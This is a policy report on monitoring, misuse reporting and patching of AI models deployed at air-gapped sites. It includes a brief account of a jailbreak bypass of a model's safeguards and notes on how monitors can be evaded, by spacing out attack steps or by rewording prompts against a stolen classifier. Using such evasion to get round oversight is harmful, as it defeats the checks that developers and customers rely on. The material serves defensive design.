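A case from June 2026 shows how a developer can respond when a model isn't isolated. Researchers at Amazon used a prompting technique to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier in about two weeks that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier applies to all users and causes more false alarms in ordinary coding work. The bypass was minor, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic learned of it from a report by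 the researchers, not from its own monitoring, and an isolated customer could also choose to send such a report.

An isolated site can still benefit from what the developer learns from its hosted customers. The developer builds those lessons into the next version and delivers it to the site, even though the site has contributed nothing. The benefit shrinks as the site's work becomes more unusual, because hosted customers are unlikely to run into the errors a model makes with classified sensor data or with one power plant's control system.

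### How far testing before delivery can make up for this

Testing can replace some of the missing volume. A developer can run 600,000 requests through the model before delivery instead of waiting five years for them. If the test questions have known answers, the developer can also recognise nearly every failure, which users at a site can't.

A developer can also get more out of a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given unwanted behaviour, instead of only noting whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let the researchers forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, 12,000 test queries could cover the 12 million requests that the hundred sites in the illustration make in a year.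 However, the developer has to decide in advance which behaviours to look for, and the test queries have to resemble real use. A customer whose work is secret may be unable to supply realistic examples, although it could run the tests itself.

Testing is less able to anticipate attackers. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Within three days of the release, the US government knew about the Amazon researchers' bypass. That bypass was narrow and the outsiders had been looking for something much broader, so it doesn't mean the tests had failed.

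Anthropic wrote at the launch that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The tests were always meant to work together with monitoring after release. At an air-gapped site, either the customer takes on that monitoring or the model has to pass stricter tests before delivery.

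## Can the customer do the monitoring and report what it finds?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a system that looks for misuse across many conversations without letting the developer's staff read them. Both systems are for connected customers and would need changes to work behind an air gap, but much of their division of work between developer and customer could carry over to an isolated site. It is harder to make sure that the customer reports what it finds.

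### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic created Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in response to customers who objected to its 30-day retention rule. It worked on the design with more than 100 of them, announced EFS on 1 September 2026, and opened a public beta in November.

A customer's request goes to the hosted model as usual. The prompt and answer then go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen log-ins. If they find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations in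 its own records and decides what to do.

Anthropic's staff don't have to review anything. Wells Fargo, a bank that helped shape the design, summed it up for Anthropic as "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

When customers use Claude through Bedrock or Google's own managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data stays in the provider's environment. Bedrock already worked this way under the retention rule. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores the traffic, its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it doesn't share these records with the model's developer. So a third party can already monitor a closed model for its developer.

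In return, the customer gives up several features under EFS, including new batch jobs and Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and the document makes no exception for EFS.

The customer also has to staff the alert queue, as Pogorelec (2026) pointed out at the launch in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. She added that Anthropic had not said how long the rolling window is, which matters because an attacker could avoid detection by spacing out the steps of an attack.

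### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

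The customer sees the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can appeal and choose to share the conversations as evidence. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to review because it has to report such material by law.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that OpenAI's design leaves the vendor with an alert and the customer with the case to investigate. In his view, zero retention moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer rather than removing it.

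The table compares both designs with what an air-gapped site would need.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing | Air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the logs | Customer, in its cloud account | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | Customer, on site |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, if it chooses to | Customer | Customer |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic or the cloud provider | OpenAI's automated systems | Customer, with software from the developer |
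| Who sees the alerts | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer's reviewer |
| What needs a connection | The hosted model, detection and its updates | The same, plus the signal to OpenAI | Nothing from day to day; updates and reports have to cross the gap |

Both designs require the customer to trust the developer's software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written around the time of the two announcements, notes that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it", since the software has to unlock the records to search them. Neither company had explained how this works or published an independent audit. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption and attestation (a hardware-signed statement of which software is running)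 can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

An air gap removes much of this worry. The customer can let detection software read everything, because the software has no connection for sending anything out.

### Moving detection behind the air gap

Anthropic's monitoring rules apply to its most capable models on every platform, including GovCloud, as AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) confirmed in September. To follow these rules at an air-gapped site, Anthropic would have to deliver the monitoring along with the model.

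To let the customer do the monitoring, the developer has to deliver more models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, either fine-tuned or given special instructions. A site therefore needs extra chips to run them, and the developer has more weights to protect from theft. A thief who gets a classifier can also reword a request in private until the classifier lets it through, then use that wording against the developer's hosted models.

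The detection software also goes out of date. For example, a disconnected site would remain vulnerable to the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 until somebody brought in the classifier that Anthropic trained against it. Changes in the customer's work can cause problems too. If a laboratory starts a project on viruses, a biology filter tuned for its previous work may flag half of what its staff ask.

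But a local monitor has some advantages over the developer's. It can match every account to a named employee and check whether a request fits that person's job. It can also keep records for much longer than 30 days. At a generous 100 kilobytes per exchange, a month of 10,000 exchanges takes up only one gigabyte, so a site could search several years of records for very slow attacks. Privacy law and secrecy rules are more likely than disk space to limit how long a site keeps its records.

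### What a local monitoring kit contains

No standard kit for monitoring by the customer exists, but most of the parts are familiar from other security work. A reasonable kit would include tamper-evident logs, filters, a fixed test set and a trained reviewer.

A tamper-evident log shows whether anyone has changed it. The software calculates a fingerprint from each record and the fingerprint before it. A fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if anything it was calculated from changes, so changing or deleting an old record alters every later fingerprint. An administrator could recalculate them all, so someone outside the administrator's control needs to hold a recent one. A typical fingerprint is 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the conversations, which makes it easy to send out of the building.

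The log can't show that the software recorded everything. The site can check this by comparing the number of logged requests with the usage counters on the AI chips. Heavy chip use at night with no logged requests would need an explanation.

The filters check single requests. A second program, like those in the two developers' hosted designs, looks for patterns across sessions to catch insiders who split up a harmful job.

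The fixed test set is a collection of prompts that the site reruns every week or month, comparing the results with those at delivery. A model's weights change only if someone replaces or retrains them, but a filter may also stop working after a restart, or an administrator may edit the model's instructions. Comparing fingerprints of the model files catches changed weights quickly, while the test set can catch the other changes too.

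Suppose the set contains 1,000 harmful requests, and the system refused 980 of them at delivery. Small differences in the chips' arithmetic can change an occasional answer, so the count will vary slightly between runs. If each result were an independent draw with a 98% chance of refusal, the count would typically vary by four or five. A fall to 950 would mean something had changed.

A fixed test can't find faults that were there from the start and that nobody thought to test for. It also won't reveal a hidden change that takes effect only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Anyone who knows the questions can make sure the system passes, so the developer should withhold some and bring them on a visit.

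The reviewer is the most expensive part of monitoring. Clearing 100 false alarms a month takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Real misuse may turn up only a few times a year, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Airport software therefore inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they catch. A monitoring kit could similarly plant fake misuse cases among the alerts and requests.

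### When the customer polices itself

The customer has strong reason to use these monitoring tools well against misuse that harms it, but less reason when the misuse harms others or is the customer's own policy. Suppose a police force uses a model to compile files on peaceful protesters, in breach of its licence. The force's reviewer can see the requests, but he has less reason to report them because his superiors ordered them.

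Even an honest customer may prefer not to report what it finds. A report can embarrass managers, provide evidence for a lawsuit, or lead the developer to end the contract. Anthropic sends EFS alerts to the customer, and its announcement mentions no duty for the customer to tell Anthropic what came of them. OpenAI avoids this problem by having the software send a signal automatically, but at an air-gapped site somebody has to decide to send it.

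Even apart from confidentiality rules, the customer has good reasons not to leave monitoring to the developer. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that neither developer has disclosed its exact criteria for calling activity unsafe, so a customer could lose access under a standard it has never seen. Developers also have a conflict of interest. If a model's error costs a customer millions, the developer may want to blame the customer's set-up, and the customer will want its own records.

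An organisation can reduce the conflict by having the reviewer report to its auditors rather than to the managers whose staff use the model. It can also give cryptographic fingerprints of the log to an outside body, so that nobody can later rewrite embarrassing entries unnoticed. These measures work well against careless managers and frightened mid-level staff, but they do little when the leadership wants to hide something, because it also controls the auditors and the building. In that case, only an outsider with the right to read the raw logs could find out.

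### How information can leave the site

A data diode can carry reports out without letting data in. The usual design is a fibre-optic cable with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no signal can travel back. The receiving side can't confirm that a file arrived or ask for a missing piece, so the sending software repeats the data or adds error-correction data.

Nuclear plants use these devices to send readings from control systems to office networks, where engineers can study them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71, on cyber security at nuclear plants, allows data to flow only outwards from the two most protected levels of a plant's network. This suits plant operators because they worry more about sabotage than about leaked readings.

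An intelligence agency has the opposite priority, so it typically points its diodes inwards to let documents into the secret network and nothing out. A monitoring report can't leave through such a diode. Adding an outgoing diode would give an intruder a way, although a clumsy one, to send instructions in and get secrets out. Many malware families in ESET's survey could only send data out, and an outgoing diode alone would have suited them. A diode controls the direction of data but not its content, so someone still has to check what goes through it.

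The site may let its reviewer write a summary of each incident and have a security officer approve it for release. To help with the editing, the site could run a tool such as Privacy Filter behind the air gap. OpenAI released this small open-weight model in April 2026 to find and mask personal information in text. But a tool made to find names and addresses may miss other secrets, such as the depth of a submarine. The summary is often most useful to the developer when the reviewer reproduces the fault with invented data. For example, if the monitored model misreads tables with merged cells, a table of made-up fruit prices may show the problem just as well as the real one.

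Bare counts are easier to approve, but they can also reveal sensitive information. If an intelligence agency's requests triple in a week, an outsider may guess that it is dealing with a crisis. Rounding the figures and sending them a few months late makes such guesses harder, but the delay also means the developer learns of faults later.

A developer can learn much more by sending staff with security clearances to visit the customer than from the customer's reports. A visitor can read the logs on site, ask users what happened and try variations of a failure, but can take away only the notes that the customer approves. Visits don't scale well. Visiting 50 isolated customers twice a year, for three days each time, would take 300 working days a year. That is more than one engineer can do, and few engineers have the right clearance.

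### A monthly report without any prompts

The following table is a made-up report from a site with 10,000 requests a month. The monitoring software planted 20 fake misuse cases among them. Each fake contains a code that the reviewer sees only after reporting the case, and only the developer knows how many fakes there were.

| Item | This month |
|---|---|
| Requests from users | 10,000 |
| Alerts on real requests | 97, of which the reviewer judged 3 to be misuse and 94 harmless |
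| Planted cases found | 15 codes |
| Errors reported by users | 9: 6 wrong figures taken from tables, 2 invented sources, 1 other |
| Fixed test set | 979 of 1,000 harmful requests refused (980 at delivery) |
| Model files | Fingerprints match those at delivery |
| Detection software | 94 days old; off for 2 days |
| Log | Latest fingerprint |

The developer can infer that the installation is probably healthy. The false-alarm rate is 94 in 10,000, or 0.94%, close to the expected 1%, and the test result is within its normal variation. A report of only two alerts in the whole month would have suggested that someone had turned the filters down.

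The site found 15 of the 20 planted cases, or 75%. If it catches real misuse at the same rate, the three confirmed cases suggest that about four occurred and it missed one. But 20 cases are a small sample, and the true rate could be from about 50% to 90%. If the site found 75% of 240 planted cases over a year, the range would narrow to about 70% to 80%. The estimate also assumes that planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones, but an experienced insider would try to make real misuse harder to spot.

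The six wrong figures are harder to interpret, because users report only the errors they notice. If they notice one in ten, there were about 60. The count becomes more useful when other sites use the same categories. If 30 of 100 sites report more wrong figures from tables after installing the same version, the developer can test that version on its own tables and will probably find the fault. Comparing reports this way recovers part of what the developer loses when it can't pool the sites' records, but it works only if the categories are narrow enough. The developer would learn almost nothing from the same six errors filed under "other".

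The developer can't learn how users misused the model in the three cases. They may have found a wording that also works on its hosted models, and the developer can't train a classifier to block that wording without seeing it. It also can't tell whether one person kept trying or misuse was spreading through a department.

The developer also can't rule out a false report. The planted codes make it hard to invent one out of laziness, because a site that never reviewed its alerts wouldn't have them. A customer that controls the machines could extract the codes from the software, but that would be deliberate deception.

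### Do operators notice and report faults?

Industrial operators say they detect incidents faster than security firms' casework suggests. In the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, nearly half of the organisations with an incident said they had detected it within 24 hours. Yet only about 13% said they could see every stage of an attack on their control systems. Detection times exist only for incidents that somebody detected, so the first figure probably overstates how quickly the industry detects incidents, especially given the poor monitoring that Dragos found at many plants.

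Hospitals offer better evidence on reporting, because medical devices, like isolated AI models, fail where the manufacturer can't see them. In *Medical Devices* (1986), the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The more serious problems were less likely to reach it. At the time, only manufacturers and importers had to report problems. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990.

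The new duty did not solve the problem. After contaminated endoscopes had infected patients and a surgical tool had spread hidden cancers, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals. It announced in 2016 that some had not filed required reports of deaths and serious injuries. Staff often didn't know the rules or hadn't been trained in them, and the FDA doubted that these hospitals were unusual.

Manufacturers also file some reports late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than four million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them within the 30 days the rules allow and about 9% after more than six months.

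Isolated sites should expect to under-report AI errors even if nobody is hiding anything, because users may not suspect the model. An analyst who finds a wrong figure in a summary will often correct it, assume he asked the question badly, and carry on. Similarly, a nurse who finds a patient with the wrong dose may blame a colleague or herself before she suspects the pump. A low count of reported errors is therefore weak evidence that there were few.

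### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has done much better with a voluntary scheme. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. An isolated site that doesn't report a new jailbreak leaves other users unwarned, much like TWA's pilots.

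The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database. The FAA agreed not to penalise most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. NASA also sends out safety alerts and a monthly newsletter based on the reports, so pilots can see that somebody reads them. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

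People choose what to report, so these numbers don't show how often mistakes happen, as NASA itself warns. But the scheme is a good way to discover that a particular kind of mistake exists, which is also what a developer most needs to learn from its isolated sites.

Hospital staff who report a faulty device mostly get extra paperwork and possible blame, while pilots who report a problem get protection. A scheme for AI like the one for pilots would take reports from individual users and reviewers as well as from their employers. A neutral body would receive the reports, remove details that identify the site, and tell the developer about the fault. The developer would promise not to end a contract over an honest mistake. For classified sites, the body would need its own staff with security clearance.

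The aviation scheme gives no protection for crimes or deliberate violations, and an AI scheme would presumably have the same limit. Such a scheme could bring in many reports of misread tables and accidental bypasses, but it would give the police force with its files on protesters no new reason to report itself.

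## How long do fixes take to reach isolated machines?

On ordinary assumptions, a fix takes about three months to reach an air-gapped model and about a week to reach a hosted one. Copying the files to the air-gapped machine takes less than an hour. The rest of the three months is spent building the fix, waiting for the next delivery, testing the new version and waiting until the site can stop the machine.

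### What a patch to a model can be

A developer can fix a fault in the weights, a filter, the model's instructions or the serving software, which loads the weights, accepts prompts and returns answers. The table gives rough estimates of the size of each patch and the requalification it needs, meaning the testing and approval required before the changed system returns to service.

| Patch | Rough size | Example of a fault it fixes | Requalification |
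|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | 200 gigabytes to over a terabyte | The model misreads tables with merged cells | Weeks: the full test set and samples of the customer's own work |
| Retrained filter | About 10 gigabytes, for a filter with 5 billion weights | A new wording gets past the refusals | Days: does it stop the wording, and how many harmless requests does it block? |
| Changed instruction | A few kilobytes | The model gives medical doses without a warning | Days: the full test set, since any answer may change |
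| Serving software | A few megabytes to 20 gigabytes | A malicious file can take over the server | Days: the answers should stay the same as before |

The size of a patch is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. The model's instructions accompany every request, so one new sentence in them can affect answers unrelated to the fault. A warning to be careful with chemicals might make the model refuse to summarise a factory's safety sheets. A fix to the serving software can be a million times larger yet easier to test, because staff can run the same prompts before and after and compare the answers.

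Developers can also shrink a change to the weights by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the original ones and may take up less than a gigabyte. Full retraining alters nearly every weight a little, so sending only the differences saves little space. An adapter still needs the same testing as new weights, because it can change the model's behaviour just as widely.

### From the developer to the running machine

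The developer first builds the fix. Its staff reproduce the fault, train new weights or write new code, and check that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken.

The developer then signs the fix. A digital signature is a code calculated from a file's fingerprint and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. TUF, short for The Update Framework, is a published design for secure software updates, and Uptane is a related standard for cars. Both let the developer require signatures from several keys, so stealing one key isn't enough to send out a false update. TUF also recommends keeping most of the keys offline. These protections don't help if malware got into the fix before the developer signed it, a problem that Uptane leaves to other tools.

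Next, someone carries the files to the site, usually on an encrypted drive. Copying a terabyte takes about 42 minutes at 400 megabytes a second. A data diode running at one gigabit a second would take a little over two hours. Carmakers can also deliver fixes by hand. In one of Uptane's examples, a manufacturer sends USB drives to owners and dealers to fix a faulty keyless-entry system that locks people out of their cars.

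Staff scan the drive on a separate machine before they connect it to the isolated network, because all the malware in ESET's survey got across on USB drives. A virus scanner detects malicious programs but not bad weights. Some older file formats for weights can also contain code that runs when the file is opened, so a site can require a format that holds only numbers.

The isolated system then verifies the signatures and fingerprints, which catches copying errors and swapped files. Under Uptane, a car's computer also checks that the file suits its hardware and isn't older than the one it replaces.

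After that, the customer's staff test the new version on a spare machine, using the fixed test set and examples of their own work. A large model may need a whole server of expensive chips, and a site without a spare has to test on the machine everyone uses, at night or during a shutdown.

An authorized person then approves the change, and staff install it in the next maintenance slot. They keep the old version on disk in case the new one does damage. Another terabyte of storage is cheap, but the old version still has the flaw, and if the model is closed, it is also one more copy that someone could steal.

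### Ninety-five days against six

The exposure window is the time from the discovery of a flaw until the fix is running at a given site. Suppose the developer takes 5 days to build a fix and delivers updates once a quarter, so a finished fix waits 45 days on average. Requalification takes another 30 days. The site allows changes once a month, which adds an average wait of 15 days. The exposure window then averages 95 days. For a hosted model, the same fix takes 6 days, 5 to build and 1 to roll out.

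The window depends heavily on luck. It is 35 days if the fix is ready on delivery day and passes its tests just before a maintenance slot, but about 155 days if the fix misses both by a day.

The table shows how other arrangements would change the average. All the figures are assumptions, in days.

| Arrangement | Build | Wait for delivery | Requalification | Wait for slot or roll-out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
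| Hosted model | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Connected site that tests as carefully as the isolated one | 5 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| Isolated site, quarterly delivery | 5 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 95 |
| Isolated site, monthly delivery | 5 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 65 |
| Isolated site, special courier | 5 | 2 | 30 | 15 | 52 |
| Isolated site, weekly delivery of small filter updates | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 13 |

The air gap accounts for about half of the difference between 95 days and 6. The rest comes from the customer's caution, and a connected customer could choose to be just as careful. A developer can remove nearly all of the delay that isolation causes by sending a courier as soon as a fix is ready, though this adds a few trips a year.

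The fast route for filters saves 82 days. It works because a filter is small enough to test in a few days and staff can switch it off without changing the model. To test a filter, they can run it for a day or two on stored requests and count how many harmless ones it would have blocked.

The benefit of filters depends on how many flaws they can block. If people discover four serious flaws a year and each stays open for 95 days, an isolated site has an average of 4 × 95 ÷ 365, or about one, known but unfixed flaw. A hosted model has an average of 0.07. If filters can block three of the four flaws, leaving each open for only 13 days, and the last one needs new weights, the isolated site's average falls to (3 × 13 + 95) ÷ 365, or 0.37. Filters are good at stopping a known jailbreak until someone rewords it. They are much less useful when a model misreads tables, because nothing in the prompt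 looks suspicious.

A customer can also act before any fix arrives. On the first day, the developer can phone the site's security staff and tell them to block a phrase, switch off one of the model's tools, or have a person check every figure taken from a table. These measures inconvenience users, but they can cover much of the 95 days.

### How quickly industrial operators patch

Plants that run on operational technology (OT) have dealt with the same delays for decades, and their records suggest that 95 days is not pessimistic. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices visible on the internet. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days after a flaw was disclosed.

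The delay had little to do with air gaps, since all of these devices were connected. According to Wang and colleagues, operators usually put off patching until a scheduled production outage. The operators in this sample may be slower to patch than average, because a company that leaves a controller open to the internet is probably careless in other ways. Even so, the table's estimate of 50 days for a careful connected site looks optimistic for a factory.

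Suppliers have often been slow as well. SecurityWeek's *Average Patching Time for SCADA Flaws Is 150 Days* describes an older study by the security firm Trend Micro, which found that makers of the software behind operators' control screens took 150 days on average to produce a fix. AI developers have been much quicker with filters. Anthropic, for example, trained its classifier against the Amazon researchers' bypass in about two weeks. For an isolated site, the time a developer takes to build a fix therefore probably matters less than what happens afterwards.

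Regulators have accepted that operators need time to install patches. NERC writes reliability rules for the North American power grid. Its security standard *CIP-007-6* requires a grid company to review newly released security patches at least every 35 days. The company then has another 35 days to install each patch that applies to it or to write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. It can therefore still be without the patch 70 days after its release, as long as it has written the plan.

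The standard sets no maximum time for carrying out the plan. A company may write "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration" instead of a date, and a senior manager can approve an extension. The rule also covers standalone systems, because staff can bring malware into them by accident or on purpose. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management*, a 2026 summary from the body that oversees the rules in Texas, still describes the 35-day review and the choice between a patch and a plan.

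NERC's guidance also explains why operators wait. Installing a patch may require an outage, and the equipment can't be taken offline during a heatwave or a storm. The control system's maker may have to approve an operating system patch before the plant can safely use it. Changing old equipment that its supplier no longer supports may make it less reliable. NERC concludes that patching a running system is sometimes riskier than leaving the flaw in place and protecting against it another way, such as by switching off the vulnerable service.

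Only some of these reasons apply to an AI model. If a model summarises documents for a law firm, the firm can stop it for an evening with little harm. If control room operators rely on a model during emergencies, they have the same reasons to leave it alone then as a power company has to leave its systems alone in a storm. An isolated customer can also reasonably argue that fixing a flaw only outsiders could exploit is less urgent behind an air gap.

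The grid standard also contains a precedent for the fast route. Antivirus programs rely on signatures, which are patterns of known malware that go out of date quickly. NERC lets companies treat signature updates differently from other changes. It suggests that an operator's workstation where people use portable drives may benefit from always having the newest signatures, with minimal testing. Machines where a false alarm could interrupt the power supply need thorough tests first. An AI customer could likewise update a filter on a research assistant quickly, but test it thoroughly first on a system that controls equipment.

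### WannaCry in the British health service

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware began spreading by itself through a flaw in Windows file sharing. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) examined how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

Microsoft issued a patch in March for the Windows flaw that WannaCry later exploited. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told hospitals to install it. Eight weeks after the first alert, WannaCry infected 595 GP practices and 34 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals and some other services. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their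 owners could have patched them.

Medical equipment was a harder problem. Some MRI scanners ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. The suppliers managed these scanners, and hospitals couldn't update them. NHS bodies said the suppliers' support was often poor.

The health service also had no formal system for checking who had acted on its alerts, so on the day of the attack officials had to ask every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. By the evening of 14 May, two days into the emergency, 44% of GP practices had the necessary patches. A developer that sent drives to 50 isolated customers and heard nothing back would similarly not know which of them had installed the fix.

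*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to measure the damage. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day than they otherwise would have, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The researchers found no rise in deaths, although they call mortality a crude measure of harm. They cite a government estimate of £73 million for restoring data and systems, so the clean-up probably cost far more than the missed work. The damage could have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the program on the evening of the attack.

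A site on the 95-day schedule would not have had the patch in time. Microsoft had already built it, but the remaining steps take 90 days on average, and the NHS had 56 days between the first alert and the attack. However, WannaCry reached the NHS over the internet and its own broadband network, so it couldn't have entered a truly isolated site that way. The National Audit Office says trusts could have protected their old scanners by cutting them off from the rest of the network. That would have helped only if nobody brought the malware in, for example on a contractor's laptop. Once inside an unpatched network, it could have spread from machine to machine as it did in the hospitals.

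### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Attackers now tend to move faster than they did in 2017. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) reports figures from the security firm Mandiant on the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. It was 63 days in 2018, fell below zero in 2024 and is now minus seven days, which means that attackers on average start using a flaw a week before defenders can get a patch.

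Rapid7, another security firm, measured the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. In its 2026 report, the median had fallen from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 names AI and automation as causes of the drop, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*.

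Both measures cover only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most published flaws. In industry, Dragos' *Examining Public ICS/OT Exploits* (2021) found that the first public exploit, a working method of attack that anyone can copy, typically appeared within 30 days of disclosure, but only 10% of public exploits were known to have been used in real attacks. Dragos believed the true share was higher because few plants can monitor their networks.

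Releasing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out which flaw was fixed. Uptane lists this among attackers' possible goals. AI models are good at this comparison, which used to take a specialist days or weeks. Many sites run open-source serving software, whose fixes anyone can read. When the developer patches its hosted service on day 6 and publishes the change, attackers may learn from it how to break into every isolated site that won't get the fix until day 95.

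A slow patch to the serving software is less dangerous at an isolated site than you would expect from the raw figures, because an attacker still has to get across the air gap. The risk comes mainly from skilled groups that have already found a way in and can count on old flaws remaining unpatched.

An air gap gives almost no protection against jailbreaks, because they are only words. An employee can read one on his phone at home, memorize it or write it on paper, and type it in at work the next morning. Sites should therefore deliver new filters by the fastest route they can manage.

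### Why an isolated machine can't tell that it is out of date

An air-gapped computer can't check a server for newer versions, as a connected one can, so it can detect an update only after someone brings it the files. Signatures don't solve this. They show who made a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it is current, so a two-year-old filter with a known hole still has a valid signature.

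An attacker can leave an isolated machine without the latest fixes in two ways. In a rollback attack, the attacker gets the machine to install an older version than the one it has. The machine can prevent this by storing the highest version number it has accepted and refusing anything lower. In a freeze attack, the attacker withholds newer versions and presents the current one as the latest. Checking version numbers doesn't help here, because the machine never receives anything older than what it has. An employee who forgets to load the drive with the new version causes the same delay.

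TUF's answer is to put an expiry date on the developer's signed statements. One of them, the timestamp file, identifies the latest list of releases, and an automated program at the developer signs a fresh copy at frequent intervals. An update then goes roughly as follows:

1. The machine records the time at which the update begins and uses it for every later check, so that a statement can't expire halfway through.
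2. It loads the list of keys it already trusts and brings that list up to date, one version at a time. Enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones must have signed each new list.
3. It checks the timestamp file, then the file that lists the current version of each catalogue, then the catalogue itself, which gives the size and fingerprint of every update. Each must have enough valid signatures, a version number no lower than before and an expiry date that hasn't passed.
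4. It accepts the update only if the size and fingerprint match the catalogue.

If a statement has expired, the machine stops the update and reports a possible freeze attack, but the model keeps running. TUF leaves the system's owner to decide how to respond to the warning.

TUF is designed for machines that check for updates regularly. Uptane likewise assumes that cars can connect to the manufacturer, and it lists long periods offline as a risk because a car may miss a change of keys. An isolated site can handle this fairly easily if the developer puts every list of keys issued since the last delivery on the drive and the machine works through them in order.

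Choosing the expiry date is harder. With quarterly deliveries, a statement that expires after 14 days would leave the site with a warning most of the time, and staff would learn to ignore it. A statement that lasts 120 days avoids this, but someone who withholds updates can go unnoticed for up to four months.

The site can avoid the dilemma by bringing in the timestamp file more often than the updates. The file is tiny, so it could come in every week on a disc or through an inward-facing data diode, even at an intelligence agency that lets nothing out. A 14-day expiry date would then be practical. If deliveries stopped, staff would know within two weeks. If the file pointed to a new release, they would know they were behind and could ask for a courier.

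All of this depends on the machine's clock being right. If someone sets it back a year, every statement that expired during that year looks valid again. A flat battery can also set the clock back. Uptane therefore requires each of a car's computers to have a secure source of time. Most computers get the time from the internet, which an air-gapped machine can't do. Ordinary drift doesn't matter much, since even a cheap clock is unlikely to lose more than a few minutes a month.

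A satellite receiver can supply the time without sending anything out, although an attacker with a radio transmitter can imitate the signal. The developer can also include a signed date in each delivery, and the machine can then reject any earlier date. This prevents anyone from turning the clock back by years, but not from stopping it between deliveries. Using both methods is better, and a guard who checks the clock against a watch once a week would catch most of what they miss.

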